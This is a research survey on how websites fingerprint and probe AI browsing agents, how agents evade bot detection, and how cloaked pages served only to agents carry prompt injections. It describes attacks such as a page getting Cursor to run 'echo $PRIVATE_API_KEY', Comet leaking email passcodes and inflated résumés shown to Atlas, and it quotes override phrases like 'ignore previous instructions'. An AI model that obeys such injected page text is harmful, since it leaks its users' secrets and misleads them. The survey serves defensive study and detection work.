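A site that runs a test may ignore the result or use it only for statistics. Jonker and colleagues randomly sampled 108 sites with detection scripts, visited each site once by hand and five times with each of two bots, PhantomJS and a Selenium-controlled Chrome, and compared screenshots. They found differences on 50 sites, discarded those with another plausible cause, such as a broken layout, and attributed the differences on the remaining 29 sites to bot detection. Fifteen sites showed the bots fewer advertisements, ten withheld the main page or displayed an error, and a few showed CAPTCHAs, failed to load videos or left out parts of the page.

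Gundelach and colleagues measured only outright refusals, which they identified by the HTTP error codes 403, 429 and 503. Headless Chromium received one of these codes from 15.2% of sites, and the other three configurations from about 7%. 1,554 sites refused at least one configuration. Gundelach and colleagues attributed 82% of these cases to bot detection, either because the response contained a known vendor's text or because the site refused some configurations and not others.

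Chromium running without a window sends the name HeadlessChrome in its request headers. Gundelach and colleagues revisited the sites that had refused only this configuration, using headers that matched those of Chromium with a window. Of the 784 sites that responded, 75% served the page. The original refusals on those sites depended on the headers alone, so an agent's log would show a request and an error, with no script test between them.

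The opposite situation, a test without a refusal, is far more common. Almost half of the sites tested for automation, but only about 7% refused a browser with a window. A logged test is therefore weak evidence that a site will treat an agent differently. A page that loads normally does not prove equal treatment either, because this study would count altered content sent to a bot with a normal status code as a success.

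Akamai hosted 110 of the sites that refused at least one configuration. The responses from 103 of these contained no sign that bot detection was responsible, so an operator would have trouble telling such a refusal from an ordinary server error.

Studies that visit only front pages miss some refusals. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) visited several pages on each of 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026, using ordinary crawlers and two agents that chose their own links. On sites where every crawler reached at least six pages, Chromium under standard Playwright was refused on 0.2% of front pages but 10.4% of the next five pages. Refusals did not increase in this way for the agents. One agent, built on the open-source framework Browser Use, controlled Chromium through the debugging protocol without Playwright. The other moved the mouse and typed through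 the operating system.

An ordinary crawler, with no model choosing its links, nearly avoided the increase when it used a version of Playwright modified to leave fewer traces. Its refusal rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Simulated mouse movements made almost no difference. Sites were probably reacting to the way the harness drove the browser.

Sakib and colleagues also found page elements from bot-management services that ran hidden checks. These elements appeared on 17–24% of the agents' pages but only 2–11% of the ordinary crawlers' pages, even though the agents met fewer refusals. An operator should therefore log checks and refusals as separate events.

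One test may also depend on the result of another. Sakib and colleagues found that scripts queried the graphics card's name through WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, on 44.8% of pages when Playwright launched the browser, but on only 1.3% of the same pages with an ordinary launch. Scripts from the same Google advertising servers ran in both cases but made the query only under Playwright. Sakib and colleagues think defensive scripts may have made this check only after finding signs of automation. The runs also differed in whether the crawler imitated human behaviour, so the launch method is probably, but not certainly, the cause. The same script may therefore leave different traces in different harnesses.

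### When the verdict comes from a server

Many sites buy bot detection from outside companies. *Web Runner 2049* (Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, 2020) examined the JavaScript code of such services. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) reports that 14 of the 15 services in that study used modern fingerprinting techniques.

In *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic of eight popular fingerprinting services on customers' sites and found that six sent browser properties to a server for analysis. Akamai, Fingerprint Pro, Imperva and Adscore sent them in the body of a request. Sift Science put them in the address of a one-pixel image. Human Security stored them in a cookie named `px_fp`, which the browser then sent with later requests.

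An agent's network log can contain evidence of a test for automation even if the browser has no instrumentation. Akamai's message carried 132 properties in readable form, while Imperva and Adscore encrypted theirs. An operator could still detect the encrypted messages by writing signatures for the destination, the cookie's name or the form of the request.

Luo and colleagues signed up for Fingerprint Pro, the commercial service based on the FingerprintJS library, to learn how a server might assess these values. They gave a browser a consistent set of properties, visited their own site, changed one property and visited again. They tested 26 changes this way and read the service's results in their customer account.

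The service reported tampering after four of the changes: switching the user-agent string to a different browser or operating system, and altering the reported platform, operating system or browser vendor. Each made the browser's basic identity inconsistent with its other properties. The switched user-agent string received an anomaly score of about 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The service reported a bot when the language header was mismatched. The other 21 changes, which included a different canvas image, produced neither report.

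The service appears to compare broad facts about the browser, at least when only one property changes. Luo and colleagues did not test combinations, and other services may apply different rules. They also found that the service relied on its cookies more than anything else. When those cookies were kept, it recognised the same visitor even after the browser, operating system and IP address had changed, although it also reported tampering. A service can therefore recognise an agent that keeps cookies between tasks, even if the agent's browser appears different.

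### Fayolle and colleagues: twelve tools on ten honey websites

Fayolle and colleagues tested whether anti-bot mechanisms stopped AI agents and whether the agents' technical properties identified them. They built ten honey websites, each showing a clock and a short form. A tool succeeded if it reached the page and submitted the form with an identifier that changed on every load, which showed that the tool had received the live page.

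One site had no protection, seven used one mechanism each, and two combined several:

- **robots.txt**, a file that asks bots to stay away from certain pages.
- **A user-agent filter**, which refuses bots that give a known name.
- **reCAPTCHA v3**, Google's service for judging visitors in the background.
- **Prosopo**, a CAPTCHA that here required the visitor to operate a verification button.
- **Anubis**, which makes the browser solve a computational puzzle.
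- **Turnstile**, Cloudflare's mostly automatic alternative to a CAPTCHA.
- **Cloudflare's free bot blocking**, which combines two of the company's settings.

The twelve tools fell into three groups. cURL, wget and scrapy download pages without running scripts. Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer control real browsers according to a fixed program. The six web agents were OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Crawl4AI mainly extracts content and is the least like a full agent. Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, Fayolle and colleagues made 1,449 visits, including 40 by hand.

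The first two mechanisms stopped only scrapy, which obeys robots.txt by default. The results for the other five single mechanisms were as follows:

| Tool and mode | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selenium, Playwright, Puppeteer | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
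| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, default | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Crawl4AI, undetected | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, cloud | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, cloud stealth | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
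| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Skyvern | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 also passed both combinations. Some blocks occurred because the agent refused or failed to complete a challenge rather than because the site detected it. In 20 attempts, Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo challenge, and Fayolle and colleagues counted refusals as blocks. Browser Use sometimes found the right button on the same challenge but failed to click it. The Cloudflare result also depends on where the visits come from. Cloudflare admitted even cURL, probably because the visits came from university addresses with good reputations.

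Getting past a mechanism did not make an agent unrecognisable. To find the most revealing properties, Fayolle and colleagues gave each value v of a property A a score for each tool t:

V(A, v, t) = P(A = v | t) × (1 − P(A = v | other tools))

The first factor is the share of the tool's visits that had the value. The second is high when the value is rare among the other tools. ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels on every visit, and no other tool reported that size, so the value scored 1. Eight processor cores scored only 0.34 for the human visits, because the local agents ran on the same computers.

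Fayolle and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They left out the three download programs. The classifier had to tell the human visits, the automation frameworks and the individual agents and modes apart. These are its average results over ten runs:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
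| TLS | 45.4% |
| IP and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All layers | 99.3% |

IP addresses and TLS fingerprints identified cloud agents well, but local agents had the same ones as the human visitors. Browser properties identified both cloud and local agents. The classifier recognised ChatGPT Agent perfectly from TLS alone, and the agent's requests also openly identify it through two headers with a digital signature.

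The 99.3% figure is for a small set of installations that were also in the classifier's training data. All the human visits came from the researchers' two Linux computers, and each agent's repeated visits appeared in both the training and test data. On a public site visited from thousands of different computers, a screen size or number of processor cores would be much less distinctive. The study shows that these agents had stable differences in early 2026, but it doesn't show how often a real site would mistake a customer for one of them.

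### Why concealment creates contradictions

Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth features often made agents easier to detect, though the results in the table are mixed. Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past Cloudflare's blocking, which stopped its default mode, but failed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, which the default mode passed. Browser Use's stealth mode did worse than its default mode on two mechanisms and better on none.

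A browser reveals the same facts in several places. Its version, for instance, appears in the user-agent string and in the JavaScript property `navigator.userAgentData`, and also affects which features the browser supports. Software that changes only one of these makes them contradict each other. Crawl4AI ran Chromium 145 but sent user-agent strings that named older versions, and the JavaScript property exposed the difference. Its stealth mode also made a browser function report the notification permission as "default", a value that function does not normally return, and added headers falsely indicating that the visitor had followed a link from another site.

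*FP-Inconsistent* finds such contradictions systematically by counting the different combinations of two properties in the traffic of bots that evade detection. Ordinary devices produce a limited number of combinations because, for example, a given phone model has few possible screen sizes. Bots with altered properties produce many more, and the impossible combinations become detection rules. According to Gundelach and colleagues, traffic bought from 20 bot services evaded commercial detection 45–53% of the time, and these rules reduced evasion by 45–48%.

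Contradictions do not explain every failure. Browser Use's stealth mode had almost the same browser properties as its ordinary cloud mode, but 98% of stealth-mode visits came from known data-centre addresses, compared with 2% in the ordinary mode. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether this was deliberate or a configuration error.

Sakib and colleagues' results also limit the general claim. The modified version of Playwright, which removed signs of automation, reduced refusals considerably, while a generated browser profile, which replaced true values with invented ones, had almost no effect on them. Concealment can therefore work, at least for a while, and the evidence against it mainly concerns false values.

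Concealing automation can also make the logs an agent's operator relies on less reliable. When Sakib and colleagues used the modified Playwright with invented browser properties, the code that supplied the false values apparently interfered with their logging. Records of script calls were unreliable on 83% of pages, compared with 8% for standard Chromium, and often lacked the arguments needed to recognise fingerprinting.

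## Pages that probe an agent and the traces the probes leave, 2024 to 2026

The automation tests described so far examine the browser and how a program drives it, so they reveal little about the language model. An attacker who knows which model an agent uses can choose an injection that works on it, and active probes are one way to identify the model. Some of these probes leave distinctive traces in the agent-side log, while others look like ordinary task steps.

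### Identifying a model by its answers

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, showed how to identify the model behind an application, such as a chatbot, by sending the application a few questions. Asking for the model's name is unreliable. Developers often train models on other models' output, so a model may give the wrong name. Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4. An application's owner can also put a false name in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's message.

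Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions with two properties. Different models should answer them differently, and the same model should answer them similarly however an application has configured it:

Discrepancy: q* = argmax over q of E[d(LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q))]

Consistency: q* = argmin over q of E[d(s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)))]

Here q is a question, v and v′ are two model versions, s and s′ are two configurations, d measures how much two answers differ, and E is the average over all such pairs.

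A greedy search cut about 50 candidate questions to eight that worked well together. Useful types included questions about training ("What's your data cutoff date?"), sentences that mix languages, and harmful requests, which different models refuse in different words. "Who created you?" helped even when the answer was wrong, because different models gave different wrong answers. In one case, adding an instruction to disregard earlier instructions raised accuracy by 4%. Such wording is also a familiar sign of prompt injection, so it makes the probe easier to spot.

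LLMmap matches the replies to a model by converting each question and answer into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. A small neural network then combines the vectors from all eight exchanges and selects the most likely model version. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications and tested it on others with different system prompts and settings. It distinguished among 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy, and three questions were enough for 90%. A variant compares the combined vector with a database, so an attacker can add a new model without retraining the network. This variant correctly identified models left out of training 81% of the time.

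These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2024 or earlier. The approach was still in use in 2025, when *Invisible Traces* used LLMmap as one component of a hybrid method for identifying models inside applications.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested a defence that replaced any answer containing a model's name or a standard refusal. It cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other types of question recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even 30 randomly chosen everyday prompts were enough to identify models well. Checking for a list of known questions would therefore miss attackers who use different ones.

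LLMmap needs an application that returns the model's text. A website normally receives only an agent's clicks, form entries and requests, so a hostile site has to give the agent a reason to submit answers to LLMmap's queries.

### Preference questions posed as a CAPTCHA

*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) used a verification page to provide that reason. An agent that requests a weather forecast must first answer some multiple-choice questions. The service accepts any answer and records the choice.

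One question was "Choose one African animal." In 20 trials each, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times. When asked instead for the most iconic symbol of Africa, all of them chose the lion, so the answers could not tell the models apart. The list of options also affects whether the answers differ. When asked to choose a board-game token, four models all chose the meeple, a small wooden figure, but each picked a different token after Yan and colleagues removed the meeple from the list.

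Yan and colleagues generated 275 questions with language models, selected 30 that were likely to divide the models, and used another model to search for better sets of options. They then put each question to 25 models about 50 times and estimated the probability of every choice:

P(option | model) = (c + 1) ÷ (T + J)

Here c is the number of times the model chose the option, T is the number of trials and J is the number of options. Adding 1 keeps an option the model never chose from having a probability of zero.

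Suppose a question has four options, and model A chose blue in 46 of 50 trials while model B chose it in 2 of 50. The estimated probability of choosing blue is 47/54 (0.87) for A and 3/54 (0.06) for B. If an unknown agent chooses blue, that answer favours A over B by about 16 to 1. A second answer that favours A just as strongly raises the ratio to about 245 to 1, assuming the answers are independent. CAPTA multiplies the probabilities of the agent's answers for each candidate model and picks the model with the highest product.

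Ten questions identified the 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%. When Yan and colleagues asked the same models directly what they were, only 8% of the answers were exactly right.

Yan and colleagues also tested seven of the models in each of four agents: OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness. Average accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30 answers over three visits. The lowest accuracy after ten answers was 67.1%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a notice that external content is untrusted, which they think changed the model's choices.

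No agent refused the questions or warned its user, but the agents reached the service through an installed package of instructions, which mentioned that verification might be necessary. Agents that call a service directly may first ask the user for approval. The tested agents submitted their answers with tools such as curl rather than by clicking in a browser. The method should transfer to a shop's web page, but this study did not test that.

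### MARK: five page scenarios and six agents

Kang and colleagues built MARK, a system that identifies agents from their network traffic and their behaviour on specially designed pages. The script that recorded behaviour was passive, but some of the page elements worked as probes:

| Scenario | What the page contained |
|---|---|
| Working and dead buttons | Three pages with an input field and a button. Two looked identical, but only one submitted the input. The third had a working button with an icon instead of text. |
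| Scrolling | A panel with a button at the bottom, which revealed another passage |
| Hover | A button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel |
| Conflicting labels | A quiz whose answer buttons had HTML identifiers that contradicted their visible text |
| Delayed confirmation | A message that appeared 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click |

The hover page, for example, tests whether an agent finds the button by moving the pointer or takes it directly from the HTML.

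Kang and colleagues gave six agents the same instructions: visit the seven pages in order and perform one short, natural interaction on each. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between them came from the harness. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents used their own companies' models. Each agent made 30 runs, as did each of three conventional crawlers. Thirty people followed similar instructions.

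Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hover button. The other four agents never completed the delayed-confirmation page, the last of the seven. Kang and colleagues suggest that these agents plan the whole list before starting and are more likely to drop the final item. Skyvern filled in text fields without producing key presses, whereas Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed one character at a time.

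Kang and colleagues extracted 9 timing features, 36 TLS and HTTP/2 features, 35 HTTP header features and 108 behavioural features from each run. They classified the runs with Extra Trees, a close relative of the random forest, and tested the classifier by 30-fold cross-validation, holding out one run per visitor type in each fold.

| Features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 85.7% | 0.852 |
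| TLS and HTTP/2 | 76.7% | 0.744 |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% | 0.790 |
| Behaviour | 100% | 1.000 |
| All | 100% | 1.000 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which do not run scripts and so produced no behavioural record. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical network traffic, and the classifier never recognised Gemini from TLS or headers alone. Browser Use was much easier to recognise because 89% of its requests carried header combinations that a real browser would not send.

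After three requests, the classifier using all features already had an F1 score above 0.6, averaged across visitor types. TLS and headers contributed most at this stage, before the agents had done much on the page. A site could therefore use a harmless first page to classify visitors and decide what to serve them next.

The 100% result applies to a narrow setting. The behavioural features include which pages a visitor reached, so skipping the last page was enough to separate four agents from the other two. That difference depended on the seven-page task. All the people used the researchers' laptop, but removing features that might identify the visitor's machine or network did not lower the combined score. The test runs came from the same agent versions as the training runs, and Kang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

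The study also had no comparison pages without the special elements, so it can't show how much the probes helped. Probes may be unnecessary, since *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that passively recorded actions are enough to identify a model.

### Hidden requests and invisible characters

A page can also contain text, hidden from people, that instructs an agent to identify itself. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) added white text one pixel high to pages of a personal website from April 12 to 23. The text told agents to request a particular address and include the agent's name and a code for the prompt version. One of the three versions used plain language, and the other two imitated the formats of tool calls or system messages.

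The address received 48 outside requests. Eleven included the prompt code, but none of those gave a real name. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot sent the code with the name either blank or left as the placeholder "{agent-name}". Baidu's crawler once sent "a=claude" without the code. Monperrus suggests that this crawler may run on Claude, but a single request is weak evidence, especially as models often misreport what they are.

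Some requests probably involved no model. ByteDance's crawler Bytespider extracted the address from the text and visited it, in two cases with stray punctuation from the surrounding code still attached. GPTBot sent a request with the placeholder unfilled, which software that only copies addresses could also have done. The visitors in this experiment were mostly crawlers and scanners, so it is weak evidence of how often a browsing agent working for a user would comply. The experiment ended when someone reported the hidden text to the hosting provider as a policy violation.

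Defenders have designed similar probes to detect AI attackers. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, studied agents that try to break into computer networks. One lure they designed is a fake email that links to a supposedly valuable server at an address containing "thisIsATrap". They found that models often follow the link, while a skilled human attacker would probably avoid it.

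Another technique relies on characters that people and models read differently. An address can appear on screen as `site.com/page_for` but end in invisible Unicode characters that a model reads as `_LLM`. A request for `site.com/page_for_LLM` then indicates that a model read the page. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this by hiding special characters in a password. A person copied the password from a text editor, four models read it from the file, and the researchers counted a detection whenever a model's version differed from the person's. Some characters worked on all four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers did not test browsing agents, but a hostile shop could put the same characters in a discount code.

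### Turning the probes into signatures

None of these studies searched an agent-side log for signs of its own probes. The signatures below are inferred from how the probes work, and their recall and false-alarm rates are unknown.

| Probe | Possible mark in the agent-side log | Harmless event with a similar mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden request for a name | The model sends a request containing the name of an agent or model | A support form asks which assistant the customer uses |
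| LLMmap question in a form or chat | The page contains a known question and the model types an answer | A customer survey |
| Hover-only or hidden button | The agent acts on an element that was invisible at that moment | A custom checkbox drawn over a hidden standard one |
| Conflicting labels | The identifier of the chosen button contradicts its text | A developer copied a button without renaming it |
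| Invisible characters | The page contains them, and the agent's next request includes the text they encode | Some flag emoji use the same characters |
| Preference question | A verification page contains a known question | A shop's gift-finding quiz |

The remaining MARK scenarios contain almost nothing a detector could match. Dead buttons, scrolling panels and slow confirmations are common on ordinary sites, so they are suspicious only on a page already known to use them as probes.

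An operator needs to record more than a list of actions to use these signatures. The hidden-button check requires each element's size, style and position at the moment of the action, because the page may change afterwards. The invisible-character check requires the original text, since a screenshot would not show the characters. For the name check, the log must also distinguish requests the model chose to make from those the browser sent automatically, because browser headers routinely contain product names.

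### A worked log

Suppose the operator runs two of these rules on the headphone purchase. The identity rule flags any request chosen by the model that contains a name from a list of agents and models, unless the user's task mentions that name. The visibility rule flags any action on an element that the browser reports as invisible. The log is constructed:

| Step | What the log records | Flag | Was it a probe? |
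|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the shop's front page, which includes one-pixel white text | None | The text sets up the probe in step 2 |
| 2 | Agent requests `shop.example/ping?p=07&agent=claude` | Identity | Yes: correct match |
| 3 | Agent searches for "wired headphones" | None | No |
| 4 | A verification page says "Choose one African animal", and the agent selects the elephant | None | Yes: miss |
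| 5 | Agent ticks the "Wired" filter, whose standard checkbox is transparent | Visibility | No: false alarm |
| 6 | Agent sets the maximum price to $50 | None | No |
| 7 | Agent opens a product costing $39 | None | No |
| 8 | Agent adds it to the cart | None | No |

The request in step 2 matches the rule because it contains "claude", the model chose to send it, and the user asked only for headphones. The operator can confirm the match by finding the hidden instruction in the page saved at step 1. If the agent had left the name blank, as GPTBot did, the rule would have missed the probe. Flagging every request with an unexplained code would catch a probe with a blank name, but would also flag many ordinary advertising and tracking links.

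The miss in step 4 is harder to fix. The agent used a visible button and had to answer the question to see the search results. A rule that matches this exact question would work only until the site changed the wording, and Yan and colleagues generated hundreds of alternatives automatically. A page that asked ten such questions in a row would be more suspicious, because one answer reveals little, but some genuine CAPTCHAs also have several rounds.

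The false alarm in step 5 occurs because the shop, wanting a checkbox in its own style, made the browser's standard checkbox transparent and drew another in the same place. A person clicks what looks like the new checkbox, while an agent reading the accessibility tree may select the original. The operator could exempt transparent controls that have a visible replacement, but an attacker could then disguise a probe in the same way.

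The detector raised two flags, one of them correct, and caught one of the two probes, so precision and recall are both 50% in this example.

### Detectors that read action logs

Researchers have built and tested detectors that read agents' action logs to find successful prompt injections rather than fingerprinting. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small neural network to read a completed log, including the model's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Another input indicates whether an action involves an email address or website outside the user's known contacts and domains. The network predicts whether an attack succeeded and labels each step as benign, the injection's entry point, hijacked, or an injection the agent resisted.

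Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 synthetic logs, using tasks that did not appear in training. They compared it with a simpler classifier that counted features such as suspicious words and outside recipients:

| Type of log | Flagged by simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack (recall) | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary task | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Attack the agent resisted | 17.0% | 0% |
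| Harmless content resembling an attack | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The simple classifier is closer to a set of fixed signatures. It caught 90.2% of attacks that took over the rest of the task, but only 11.1% of those the agent obeyed for one or two steps before recovering. DriftNet caught 98.6% of these brief attacks. Fingerprinting probes also typically take only a step or two, so counting suspicious features across a whole log probably won't work well for them either.

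On web tasks, DriftNet detected every attack but wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other logs, its highest false-alarm rate across the five domains. Ordinary browsing often leads to unfamiliar sites, which the network can misclassify as hijacking. If 5 of 1,000 web tasks involved a successful attack, only 11% of the logs DriftNet flagged would contain one.

DriftNet could perform worse on real logs. A single model generated all the data, and the fictional people and companies in a log were enough to predict the log's label 86.9% of the time, so DriftNet may have learned some of those associations. DriftNet looks for departures from the user's task, so it would probably miss a probe that asks about a preference if the agent answers and then continues shopping.

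*AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs how an injection led to later actions. On 300 logs from each of two benchmarks, it detected an average of 97.34% of injections and located the entry point with 94.17% accuracy. It made some errors because agents strayed from the user's request without any injection. *TraceAegis* (2025) needs less information because it looks for abnormal sequences of tool calls without using the prompts or the model's reasoning. This suits an operator who runs someone else's agent.

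An operator could instead scan the pages an agent receives for injected instructions. This might catch the hidden text in step 1 of the worked log before the agent obeyed it. However, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that such detectors wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs at their default settings. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, they missed almost every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. At the same rate, one of them, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection in another benchmark, BIPIA, so a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to different content.

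*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives one reason why detectors' scores can mislead. It examined prompt-injection detectors that read a model's internal activity. Earlier work had scored them at 0.93 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far it had progressed, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation without using the injected text. A detector for fingerprinting probes could rely on similar cues if, for example, every verification page in its training data were hostile. Its test set would therefore need genuine CAPTCHAs, surveys and custom checkboxes at the same points in the task as the probes.

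## Attack pages shown only to agents, 2025 and 2026

A site that has recognised an agent can send it a page that no person receives. Other people are then unlikely to notice an attack on that page, and the attacker can write it for that particular agent. Vardanyan describes an attack that worked without either advantage. Researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background, but anyone who opened the page's source code could find them. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise the page, Comet followed the instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

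### Zychlinski's two-stage attack

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) proposed combining fingerprinting with cloaking so that only agents receive the attacker's instructions. The attacker controls a web server and knows how traffic from agents in general, or from one popular agent, differs from people's. The attacker aims to make the agent do something its user did not authorise, such as sending out private data, without the user or security crawlers noticing.

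The site first checks for signs of an agent, such as automation properties or a data-centre address. The server then sends the malicious page only to visitors that strongly resemble an agent. People, known security crawlers and visitors it can't identify get a harmless version. An attacker who follows this rule will miss some agents but will rarely expose the attack.

A server that identifies agents by the visitor's address, TLS message or headers can make even its first response malicious. To read `navigator.webdriver` instead, the server must first send a page with a script, then either change that page or wait for the next request. This leaves more evidence in the agent's browser.

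In Zychlinski's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the products on a site. The cloaked page looks normal but contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the user's browser history and cookies to the attacker. The instructions can also include finishing the summary, so the user receives a plausible answer and suspects nothing.

### The documentation page that asked for a key

Zychlinski tested a simpler version on an internal website that showed people a page of programming documentation. When the server identified an agent, it instead sent a page asking the agent to authenticate itself with the value of an environment variable, a setting stored on the user's computer. The variable held a secret key, and the page supplied the command for reading it, `echo $PRIVATE_API_KEY`. After authenticating, the agent would receive the real documentation.

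The visitor was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded with all three models.

This shows that the two stages can work together, but not how often they would. Zychlinski tested one site, one coding tool and three models from 2025, and did not report the number of attempts. Zychlinski also reported no detection rate, so we don't know how often the server would miss an agent or mistake a person for one. Cursor could read the key this way because it can run commands on the user's computer, which an agent confined to a browser cannot do.

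Removing hidden text before the model reads a page, as Zychlinski suggests, would not have stopped the attack, because the page stated its request openly. Zychlinski also suggests splitting the agent in two, so that the model that reads web pages has few permissions and passes only structured data to the model that plans the task. This might have worked, provided the page-reading model could not run commands. A third suggestion is to randomise the agent's fingerprint, but Fayolle and colleagues later found that false browser properties can make an agent easier to recognise.

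### SPLX's altered résumé

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two demonstrations by the company, which sells AI security products. In both, a server rule recognised AI visitors by their user-agent strings.

The first involved a website for a fictional designer, Zerphina Quortane. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors received a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the false claims.

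In the second, SPLX asked Atlas to rank five fictional job applicants from their web pages. The server gave AI visitors an inflated résumé for one of them, Natalie Carter. SPLX then gave the same model the résumés that people would see, as local files:

| Applicant | Score from pages served to Atlas | Score from résumés shown to people |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie Carter | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
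| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

The switch from web pages to files probably does not explain Carter's rise, because the other four scores stayed the same. SPLX gives only one ranking for each condition, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if it repeated the test.

The rule works only on visitors that identify themselves. In Fayolle and colleagues' 2026 tests, a user-agent filter stopped none of the six web agents, so an attacker would often need other signals.

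### Cloaking in *AI Agent Traps*

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies attacks on agents by target: perception, reasoning, memory, action, interactions among many agents, or the human supervisor. It lists "dynamic cloaking" among the attacks on perception.

They write that "there is evidence that malicious websites can detect visiting AI agents", but cite only Zychlinski's paper as evidence. Their contribution is the classification, and they report no new experiments. Most of the success rates they collect from other researchers are for different attacks. For example, one study of 280 static web pages found that hidden instructions changed 15–29% of AI summaries, depending on the model, but those pages did not show agents different content from other visitors.

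According to The Decoder, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap "has documented proof-of-concept attacks". However, the paper calls one of the multi-agent traps "more hypothetical".

Franklin and colleagues point out that a cloaking site can leave the malicious text out of the initial HTML and add it with JavaScript while the page loads, so an operator who scans only the first response would miss it. They also warn that if rules required agents to disclose their identity, attackers could use the disclosure to target them. ChatGPT Agent's signed headers help honest sites recognise it, but attackers could also use them to target it.

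### Prompt injections on real websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" at 1.2 billion addresses and found 27,860 matches. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 of them (43%) as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. Many of the other matches came from tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection.

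Two search engines for internet-connected servers, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels:

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Include a given word in the response |
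| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

The injections that identify AI bots are active probes, and 245 hosts used them. Most were requests for a particular response, but 598 were traps, such as instructions to contact an outside address. Public websites were therefore already using text that gets AI visitors to reveal themselves, mainly for defence.

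About 87% of all injections were invisible to people, and roughly half were in HTTP headers. An agent that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree would not normally pass those headers to its model.

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed 3.9% of injections when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received HTML or a Playwright snapshot, and 0.2% when they received the complete server response. The lower figures are partly due to errors, since about a fifth of HTML runs and a quarter of complete-response runs failed because the input was too long for some models. The test covered only summaries, not agents that could take further actions.

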